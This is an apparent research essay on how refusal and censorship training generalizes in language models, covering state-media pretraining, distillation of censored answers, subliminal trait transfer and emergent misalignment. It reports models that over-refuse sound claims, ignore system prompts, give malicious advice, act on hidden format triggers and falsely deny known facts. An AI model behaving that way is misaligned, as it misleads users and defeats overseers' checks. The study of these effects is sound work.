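Refusal training can also improve or damage a model's judgment of evidence, depending on what the refusals are paired with in training. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to reject causal claims that rest on faulty statistics, such as a survey that ignores the people who did not respond. The test prompts were instructions to act on an analysis, with no invitation to question it. The original model refused 25% of 40 flawed cases, and the trained model refused all 40. Of 281 sound claims, the trained model wrongly refused 1.1% and the original 8.9%.

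A control model received the same training, but with the replies shuffled so that they no longer matched the claims. It wrongly refused 91.1% of the sound claims and handled 5% of the flawed cases correctly. An automatic grader had scored it at 56%, presumably because the grader accepted refusals that the stricter raters rejected.

A model trained to avoid a topic falls somewhere between these two models. Its refusals follow a consistent rule, unlike the shuffled ones, but the rule does not depend on the evidence. The model refuses to confirm both a well-documented massacre and a baseless rumour about the same day. If it learns to refuse because of the subject, its judgment on other subjects may not change. If it learns to distrust contested claims in general, it might reject a sound drug trial along with the ministry's statement. It would then be using evidence less well without deferring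 to officials.

Yin's results come from one model family, and AI models did the rating. Nearly all of the sound claims also resembled the training data. The trained model named the specific flaw in each bad claim but almost never checked a calculation, so it may have learned to recognise familiar kinds of error rather than to examine evidence in general.

### Models that stop refusing

If refusing requests and repeating official views were the same habit, a model that stopped refusing would also stop repeating those views. Researchers can test this with helpful-only models, which developers make to comply with every request, however harmful. Their main purpose is to let researchers measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would hide. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, studied several of these models, including two that other people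 had made from Qwen models.

Both models often gave strongly pro-government answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, especially when the questions were in Chinese. These answers played down human rights concerns and left out critical views. In a comment below the study, one of its authors gave figures for how often models refused or took the government's side. The table lists refusals and pro-government answers separately, with the models' reasoning switched on.

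| Model | Refused | Pro-government answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as released | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| The same model, edited to stop refusing | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Jinx-32B, a helpful-only Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

The edit removed every refusal, but the share of pro-government answers rose by 24 points and the share of independent answers fell slightly. With reasoning switched off, the edited model did a little better. Refusals fell from 20% to zero, pro-government answers rose from 79.5% to 91.5%, and other answers rose from 0.5% to 8.5%. Jinx looks freer, but the author gave no figures for Qwen3-32B, the model it came from, so the table doesn't show how much the helpful-only training changed.

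Refusing to answer and holding an official view can therefore be separate behaviours, as Ko's test of another edited Qwen model also suggested for Taiwan. The likely reason is that the developer trained both whether the model answers and what its answers contain. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found a comparable split in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where alignment training made the output politically balanced but left the partisan structure in the model's activations intact. None of the methods tried on censored Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) eliminated false answers, although the models sometimes answered the same questions correctly.

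When Khursheed and colleagues trained their own helpful-only versions of two Qwen models, refusals on China's sensitive subjects fell, and in some cases so did pro-government answers. All of that training was in English, yet refusals fell in Chinese as well. Refusals on these subjects fell even in the simplest versions, which, unlike some of the others, were not trained on examples that discouraged censorship. Conversely, training Qwen3-8B to refuse political requests made it refuse dangerous ones too. Refusal seems to carry over from one subject to another, while the content of the answers depends more on the particular model and how its developer trained it.

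### More refusal is not more deference

In Khursheed and colleagues' tests of helpful-only models, fewer refusals went with more acceptance of users' claims and less obedience to instructions to refuse. Most of the models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained not to refuse may generalise to not questioning absurd statements. Most of the models also ignored a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, though they could follow other system prompts.

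Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether changing a model's sycophancy also changes how often it refuses harmful requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on flattering replies and used a technique that varied how much of the flattery each model retained. In the largest model, the technique cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same replies, but refusal rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest, refusal fell. When the technique increased sycophancy instead, refusal again did not change consistently.

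Sycophancy and refusal were linked when the user applied pressure. After ordinary training on flattery, the models gave in much more often to harmful requests that ended with a plea to comply. Selected versions with less sycophancy recovered part of the lost refusals, about 95% in the largest model. A less deferential model therefore sometimes refuses more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if refusals were a sign of deference.

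An increase in refusals after training on a restricted topic is not evidence that a model trusts officials more, because a count of refusals does not measure that trust. These experiments measured deference to users, but Kumar and Chopra found that a model can resist users while yielding to sources. The experiments therefore do not rule out that refusal training changes trust in officials.

Training on answers has a more obvious way to increase deference than training on refusals does, because an answer shows the model which claims to accept and what voice to use. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety that were factually accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine. The model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58, although none of the answers mentioned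 delusions. Answers that give an official line resemble this training more than refusals do, since they also combine claims with a distinctive voice.

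## Experiments that train on state media or on a censored model's answers

Training a model to reply "I can't discuss that topic" doesn't necessarily change its account of 1989, but training it on state news teaches it a new account. The edited Qwen models kept giving pro-government answers after they stopped refusing, which suggests that the two kinds of training have separate effects.

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), the forerunner of this research, compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, which is subject to Chinese censorship, with embeddings trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Words such as "democracy" tended to lie closer to negative adjectives in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, while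 words for the Communist Party tended to lie closer to positive adjectives. Yang and Roberts then built programs that rated news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. The programs rated headlines on these subjects differently.

### Adding state news to a Llama model

Both researchers later joined a larger team that ran a similar experiment on a language model. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news that the Chinese state had scripted, another on other news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on general Chinese text from CulturaX, a large public collection of web pages. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, the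 researchers chose Llama 2 because it had previously been trained on little or no Chinese state media.

The researchers asked each version about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a baseline Llama 2 trained without the extra documents. If the extra documents had no effect, each version would give the more pro-government answer about half the time. When the questions were in Chinese, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80% of comparisons.

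After training on 64,000 articles, the model reversed some of its answers. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model replied that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The trained model replied that China is a democracy whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy", the Party's own phrase.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text. Training on more Chinese text therefore explains only part of the shift. The general text also contained some state media. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese text, to state-coordinated articles, and the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. These articles may account for some of the general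 text's effect, so the comparison may understate the effect of state media.

The 80% figure counts how often the trained model's answer was more favourable, not by how much. Slightly warmer answers could produce the same figure as complete reversals. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* also cautions that recently added documents influence a model more, so the same 6,400 articles would probably have much less effect if they were scattered through the original pretraining data.

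The effect also spread to languages that the added documents did not use. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's companion website, reports the largest spillover for languages with writing systems similar to that of the documents, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. These languages share many tokens with the training text, so changing how the model handles those tokens affects them too. The effect was weaker in English. According to a set of reading notes with the same title as the paper, *State media control influences large language models*, the team trained the model with LoRA, used GPT-4o as the judge and replicated the result on Llama 3.1.

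### Which governments benefit

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If a model has learned about China partly from state media, its Chinese answers should be more favourable than its English ones. Osmonbekov reports that the share of comparisons in which they were more favourable ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. For GPT-3.5, nine human annotators who did not know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

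Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United Kingdom and the United States. The result for Russia and North Korea is less certain than the one for China, because the annotators who read GPT-3.5's answers found no meaningful difference on questions that were not about China.

The models trained on Chinese text were not kinder to the British and American governments, though they should have been if the text had taught them to trust authority in general. A simpler explanation is that they absorbed how Chinese sources write about each country, and those sources are friendlier to the Russian and North Korean governments than to the American one. An audit of 37 countries is consistent with this. The models gave more favourable answers about a government in its own country's language than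 in English, and the gap was larger where the press was less free. This suggests that governments benefit when their controls shape the text that models learn from.

None of these tests measures source deference, because the judges decided only which of two answers reflected more positively on a leader or an institution. A model could praise a health ministry and still answer in line with a trial that contradicts it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". He is worried that readers can't see that an answer began as propaganda, but the remark also applies to deference. A model trained on a hundred reports of a record harvest can learn to state that the harvest was good without learning to treat the agriculture ministry as reliable.

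State media could still teach the second lesson. If thousands of articles quote ministries and none reports that a ministry was wrong, "the ministry announced" becomes a good predictor that the text will treat the claim as true. The three versions of Llama would be well suited to testing this. A researcher could measure D, how much more a model yields to officials than to strangers, on questions about medicine and trivia. If D were higher in the version trained on scripted news than in the version trained on general web text, the state's scripting would be the likely cause, since both versions were trained on additional Chinese text.

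Newer commercial models behave much like the older ones. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, covers nine of them, and all gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, at 59%, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. The researchers excluded any question that a model refused in either language. A judge looking for praise usually prefers a full answer to a refusal, so counting refusals would have treated them as disapproval. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

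### Thirty answers about Taiwan

A model could learn an official line indirectly from news articles, or more directly from the answers of another model that already repeats it. Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek made six small models this way, using about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1 to train Qwen and Llama models.

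Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested whether R1's censorship had carried over to the six small models trained on its answers. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models treated as safe. R1 had given 97.3% of these prompts a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been part of China's territory, and had refused the other 2.7%. The six small models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4%.

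This is hard to reconcile with Rager and colleagues' finding that the largest of the six models, built on Llama 70B, refused topics in every category sensitive to the Party. The two teams used different prompts and criteria for a refusal, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers slipped into DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. To find out how many are enough to make a model censor its own answers, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a small number of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, about 3% of the training set, the fine-tuned model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

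Ordinary quality checks would probably not have detected the change. The student scored 81.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% for a student trained without the Taiwan answers. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 43.4%, compared with 41.9% for the other student.

The censorship spread from Taiwan to similar subjects. As the researchers added more of these answers, the student also censored more questions from ten other categories that R1 avoids, although the effect was weaker than for Taiwan. However, Qwen's developer had already trained it under Chinese content rules, so the new examples may partly have brought out behaviour it had already learned. Repeating the experiment on an American model would help to show how much of the spread came from that earlier training.

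The student also skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. R1's censored answers contain no reasoning, so the student had apparently learned their format as well as their content. Naseh and colleagues note that an answer without reasoning is not necessarily wrong. But a model that skips its reasoning might get worse at comparing a ministry's statement with evidence from a trial, without becoming any more trusting of officials.

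The choice of examples and the form of their answers also mattered. When trained on ten randomly chosen Taiwan examples, the student gave censored answers to 82.0% of the test questions. Choosing ten that covered different aspects of the subject raised this to 84.5%. Replacing R1's stock answers with one fixed refusal raised it to 98.5%, perhaps because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn. The comparison doesn't show whether stock answers, which contain claims, spread further to other subjects than refusals do.

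### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

A student model trained on a censored teacher's answers might pick up the teacher's restriction even if the developer removes every answer about China. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. In their experiments, the trait passed to the student when both models came from the same base model, but not when they started from different weights.

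A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and let t be the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jt. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

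s = η JᵀJt.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

s · t = η (Jt) · (Jt) = η |Jt|².

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student starts from different weights, t isn't the difference between the two models and the student has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

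The formula also implies that if the trait hardly changes the teacher's output on the training prompts, Jt is close to zero and the student barely changes.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied a trait closer to censorship. They altered a teacher's activations so that it refused fewer harmful requests, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student from the same model on those answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and the strongest alteration, the teacher gave unsafe replies to 92 of 100 harmful test requests, up from 4. The student gave 60, compared with 6 for a control student that learned from the unaltered teacher. The share of the change that passed to the student was therefore

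(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

Llama-2-7B was slower to change. The student gave only 5 unsafe replies when its teacher gave 45, but it took on 25% to 32% of the teacher's change under the two strongest alterations.

A teacher that refuses less may also sound more willing in its harmless answers, so the student could have learned from this visible difference in tone rather than a hidden signal. Either way, filtering out dangerous subjects would have removed nothing. The experiment transferred a loss of refusals, whereas censorship adds refusals, so the result may not apply to censorship.

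### DeepSeek as a finance teacher

The American company CTGT ran the most direct test of whether Chinese censorship passes from one model to another through unrelated training data. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with a few hundred examples that contained nothing sensitive in China. Semafor reported the result in July 2026, during a US government debate about the risks of Chinese open models.

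CTGT's own account is a forum post by cgorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else. One pair matched the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely (0.948) with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese questions and their counterparts differed by 45.45 points. Each student model's gap was within one point of the gap for the model it had started from.

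Semafor reports that DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The student model, however, replied that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

Some commenters on the post thought the result was obvious, since lessons on finance contain no censorship to copy. Another replied that the test was meant to check for subliminal learning, in which a trait can pass through data on an unrelated subject. cgorlla accepts that the literature predicts no transfer here, because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models.

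That concession limits what the null result shows. A bank that distils DeepSeek into an American model for financial work has some reason to think the student will still discuss Tiananmen. The study offers no such reassurance about distilling one Qwen model into another, or about DeepSeek's own next small model. cgorlla plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it told Semafor that the ones it ships do not use Chinese models.

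The paired design could also miss changes in deference. It subtracts the score for the answer about another country from the score for the answer about China, so if the student had come to trust every government more, both scores would have shifted together and the gap would have stayed the same. The design would also have missed a change in how the student judges drug trials.

### How much the shared base matters

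More recent experiments suggest that a shared base makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student named the animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the typical size of the increase in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are families of open research models.

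| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are far above chance, but the larger effects in Pythia often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

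The evidence for larger chat models is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students named cats, dogs and tigers no more often after training on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher. Swapping the teacher and student models made no real difference. But Tang and colleagues cite another study that found a few modest cases of transfer between different models through numbers, and two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

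Tang and colleagues found stronger evidence of transfer between different models when they changed the training method. The student generated ordinary text and was trained to bring its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same base had no consistent advantage. CTGT used a related method, in which the student also learned from corrections to its own attempts. The difference in base models may therefore not be enough to explain why DeepSeek's censorship did not transfer.

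The small number of examples is not a complete explanation either. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the transfer from a few hundred texts, each used several times, that they got from 20,000. The subject of the text may matter more. Much of the preference for bears passed through the probabilities that the teacher assigned to animal names, which never appeared in the text. When they left animal names out of the calculation, the transfer fell sharply. "Bear" is a possible next word at many points in general web text, but there are very few points in the solution to an options-pricing problem where DeepSeek's views on Taiwan would alter the next token. Jt in the formula would therefore be close to zero.

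Some models also seem to show little or no subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested it with preferences for animals, actors and politicians in three model families. Qwen showed the largest effect, Gemma a smaller one, and the French model Ministral essentially none. GPT-OSS could be like Ministral, and another American student model might then have inherited more from DeepSeek.

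A student model that mentions ministries more often after training on a censored model's numbers does not necessarily trust ministries more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) similarly points out that a student that names owls more often may have acquired the teacher's preference or merely the concept of an owl. To test for trust, a researcher would have to train one copy of a model to avoid Chinese politics, train a second copy on the first one's answers about an unrelated subject, and then ask the second copy to choose between the ministry and the trial.

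## Experiments in which narrow training changes a model's character

Training a model on one country's politics could make it side with a health ministry only if the training also changed its behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. Narrow training sometimes has effects that broad, and the best-studied case involved training on computer code.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning, and none of the requests mentioned security. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

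The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Another model scored the replies for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned replies about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The trained model told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate of misaligned replies was about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

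To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained other copies on different data. Copies trained on secure code did not become broadly malicious. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not become broadly malicious either. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Losing refusals and acquiring a bad character are therefore different changes, although Khursheed and colleagues found that models trained never to refuse often support users' delusions.

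The most informative control kept the same insecure code as the replies and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The broad misalignment disappeared on the usual questions. Both models learned to write the same flaws, so the flaws cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply. Someone who adds a flaw to a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes the same flaw because a teacher asked for it is being helpful.

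The misalignment did not disappear completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the teaching experiment, then asked the test questions in a similar setting, with a user who was preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 7.1% of the time in that setting, but almost never did after training on secure code. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

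By the same logic, the effect of training a model to avoid a topic may depend on what the training replies imply about the speaker. A frightened employee or a lawyer bound by a court order could say "I can't discuss that", and a training example without a stated reason is consistent with both.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports has also produced emergent misalignment. The reason is not obvious, because a model trained on bad medical advice could seemingly lower its training loss just as well by learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

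In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned, but only if training discourages wider changes. They trained models on bad medical advice and added a KL penalty on changes in other domains. These models gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the models became generally misaligned.

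They give two reasons why training favours the general version. It reaches a lower loss on the medical examples, even after allowing for the size of the change to the model, and it loses less performance when shifting the trained parameters in other directions. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for narrow versions by varying the learning schedule, and found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss.

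How hard the narrow version is to learn depends on which concepts the model already has. Pretraining text contains many villains, so a general concept of malice may be easy to strengthen. It also contains many press officers and state newspapers, so a general concept of speaking for the authorities may be just as easy to strengthen. This is a guess, and even for malice, Turner and colleagues leave open how the concept forms and why it is easier to learn than the narrow version. A direct test would train two models on answers that repeat the official line, one with a KL penalty on questions where officials and the evidence disagree and one without, and compare their losses.

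Ordinary ways of restraining training do not seem to help much. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured how often they did so in others. If p is the share of such answers in the trained domain and q the share in another domain, the results lie close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p).

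Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 (invented values). If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the result for home repairs is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which converts back to 54% unsafe answers. If weaker training produces unsafe answers to only 50% of medical questions, the share for home repairs is still 31%.

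Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly made the behaviour spread less only when the model also learned it less. For unsafe advice, training only the last few layers did reduce the spread relative to how much the model learned. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its original answers in other domains, and none of these settings does that.

Sycophancy resembles deference more closely, and it spread almost completely. Models that flattered users on legal questions did so about equally often on questions about finance, security and sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. If deference to sources spread the same way, a model that learned it from political answers would show it just as strongly in medicine. But every training example in this experiment displayed sycophancy. In topic-avoidance training, some answers that give the official line display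 trust in an official source, but refusals to discuss 1989 don't.

### What the model is doing matters more than the topic

The spread also depends on the task the model performs in the training examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained a separate model on harmful replies from each of the twelve combinations and tested each model on all twelve.

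Misalignment spread more strongly to new topics within the same task than to new tasks within the same topic. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine tended to tutor badly in finance too, but was less likely to write misaligned critiques. Training on bad advice also strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. Models gave more misaligned answers to open-ended prompts than to prompts that left little room for a coherent bad answer.

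If censored models showed a similar pattern, a topic's distance from Chinese politics would be a poor guide to whether the model's answers about it are safe. Training a model to give the official line on factual questions might change its answers to factual questions about drugs more than it changes its summary of a speech by Xi Jinping. The user with the ministry's statement and the trial asks the model to judge between two claims, so she would be most at risk if the training set contained many such judgements, all favouring the official claim.

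Askin and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easily reversed. Training on good replies from almost any cell of the grid reduced it to near zero, whatever the bad replies had been about. Developers of restricted models normally train them on many ordinary replies as well, which may cancel much of the spread. Training on examples of good behaviour beforehand seems to offer less protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining a model on more stories of well-behaved AI did not make it resist later fine-tuning on harmful advice. One such model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity". The model acquired an authoritarian opinion from financial examples, but this does not show that it would defer more to authority.

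### Harmless examples with odd results

Harmless training examples can also change a model's character. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-14B trained only to name a city when given a number. The answer to 91, for instance, was "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. No example contained politics, yet the model brought up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted.

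An experiment that trained a model to use archaic names for birds had a similar result. The model also answered that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. The training had evidently shifted its answers on other subjects to that period as well.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a third case, from earlier work on "weird generalization". Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples and gave the 90 answers a distinctive format. The model behaved normally unless a question used that format, in which case it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and became broadly misaligned.

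These cases are closer to censorship than insecure code is, because a reader who checked the examples one at a time would find little wrong with them, and the same is true of many answers that follow an official line. A reply that uses Beijing's name for an event, or cites a ministry's figure for a harvest, may be harmless alone, but a thousand such replies are good evidence about who is speaking. The food-safety answers that Graham and colleagues used were also like this.

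### Changes that appear only after a cue

A developer who trains a model to avoid political topics mixes relatively few political examples with many ordinary ones. This mixing reduces emergent misalignment on the usual tests, but may leave some that those tests don't detect.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned replies to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had limited the bad behaviour to fish and the sea, but within those subjects it had spread beyond requests for recipes.

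The same happened with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave misaligned replies to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when instructed in the system prompt to answer in the form of a Python string, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned replies 22.3% of the time. The rate with the same system prompt was much lower, at 0.41%, for a model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations.

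If a content restriction spread like this, the answer a user gets could depend on which country's ministry made the statement. A model trained to give the official line about China, and ordinary answers about everything else, might defer to China's health ministry on a drug but judge a Brazilian ministry's claim correctly. Similarly, CrowdStrike suggested that words such as "Uyghurs" might trigger worse code. A test of deference should vary the country and put some medical questions in the same wording and format as the political training examples, because an average over neutral questions could miss the effect.

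### The persona argument

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for these results. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that answers users. On this view, a training example should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who calls birds by archaic names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and someone living then would also say that there are 38 US states.

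The reasoning resembles an update of odds. Compare two characters, a loyal official and an ordinary assistant. For each training reply, let

r = (probability that the official gives this reply) / (probability that the ordinary assistant gives it).

The odds in favour of the official after training are the odds before, multiplied by r for each reply. Suppose they start at 1 to 1,000, and the official is four times as likely to say that Taiwan has always been part of China. Five such replies multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. If a reply is one that both would give equally often, r is 1 and the odds do not move. (The numbers are invented, and training does not literally carry out this calculation. Its examples also repeat much of the same information, so five of them would count for less than five independent clues.)

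Anthropic makes a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its policy for training its Claude models. It says that training even quite narrow behaviour often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". It warns that if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this does not serve the user, it might generalise to being "the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person it is talking to.

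That rule produces a kind of deflection, similar to replies that send a citizen with a complaint to the official channels. The warning therefore applies to content restrictions with little change. However, it is a developer's judgement, and no experiment tests the example. Askell and colleagues present it as their current understanding, and conclude that a few rules with reasons tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints.

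*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of how well the persona argument predicts the effects of training. The researchers increased 24 traits one at a time in three models, partly by fine-tuning on 50 examples of each, and measured how the other traits changed. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the trained one. A forecast based on which traits go together in people had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the actual changes from fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A forecast that copied the results from other models given the same training had a correlation of 0.71.

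Predictions from human psychology were sometimes wrong about the direction of a side effect. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models show less care for the user and comply more with harmful requests. Different methods of training the same trait also had different side effects, which the persona argument does not explain. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the argument is broadly right but leaves out a great deal.

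### Four characters that avoidance could imply

Under the persona argument, the effect of censorship training depends on the character behind the replies. Real training sets could suggest several characters, of which four seem plausible. The predictions below are inferences from the argument, and no experiment appears to have tested them.

| Outcome | Loyal official | Cautious employee | Liar | Service obeying local law |
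|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses more | On subjects that embarrass the state | On anything controversial | Little change | Only where the law applies |
| Favours a government | Yes | Somewhat, by avoiding criticism | Only if the lies do | No |
| Believes official sources | Yes | Repeats them, without necessarily believing them | No | No |
| Obeys rules uncritically | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly, if the rule is a law |
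| Is less honest | When the state's reputation is at stake | By leaving things out | On any subject | No |

The loyal official gives the state's position because he serves the state. Replies that Taiwan has always been part of China suggest this character, as does an answer Pan and Xu quote, that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. He would believe the ministry's statement about the drug over the trial. It is less clear whether he would trust a foreign ministry as much, since someone who believes Beijing's figures may well dismiss Washington's.

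The cautious employee wants to avoid trouble. Vague refusals and suggestions to change the subject fit this character best. If asked about the drug, the employee would tell the user to follow official guidance or see a doctor, because that advice is unlikely to get the employee in trouble. On measure D, this would look like source deference. To distinguish the employee from the official, a researcher could ask the model for the probability that the drug works, or ask it to grade the two pieces of evidence without recommending anything. The employee might then rate the trial correctly, while the official would not.

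A liar knows the answer and gives a different one. The typical training reply would be "I have no information about any event on that date", from a model whose pretraining text described the event many times. This character has no particular respect for officials, so it would get more questions wrong whether or not an official had endorsed the wrong answer. Accuracy would fall, but D would stay about the same. Marks and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that must keep its instructions secret. They recommend training it to say that it can't reveal them, rather than that it doesn't know of any, because they expect the false denial to make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

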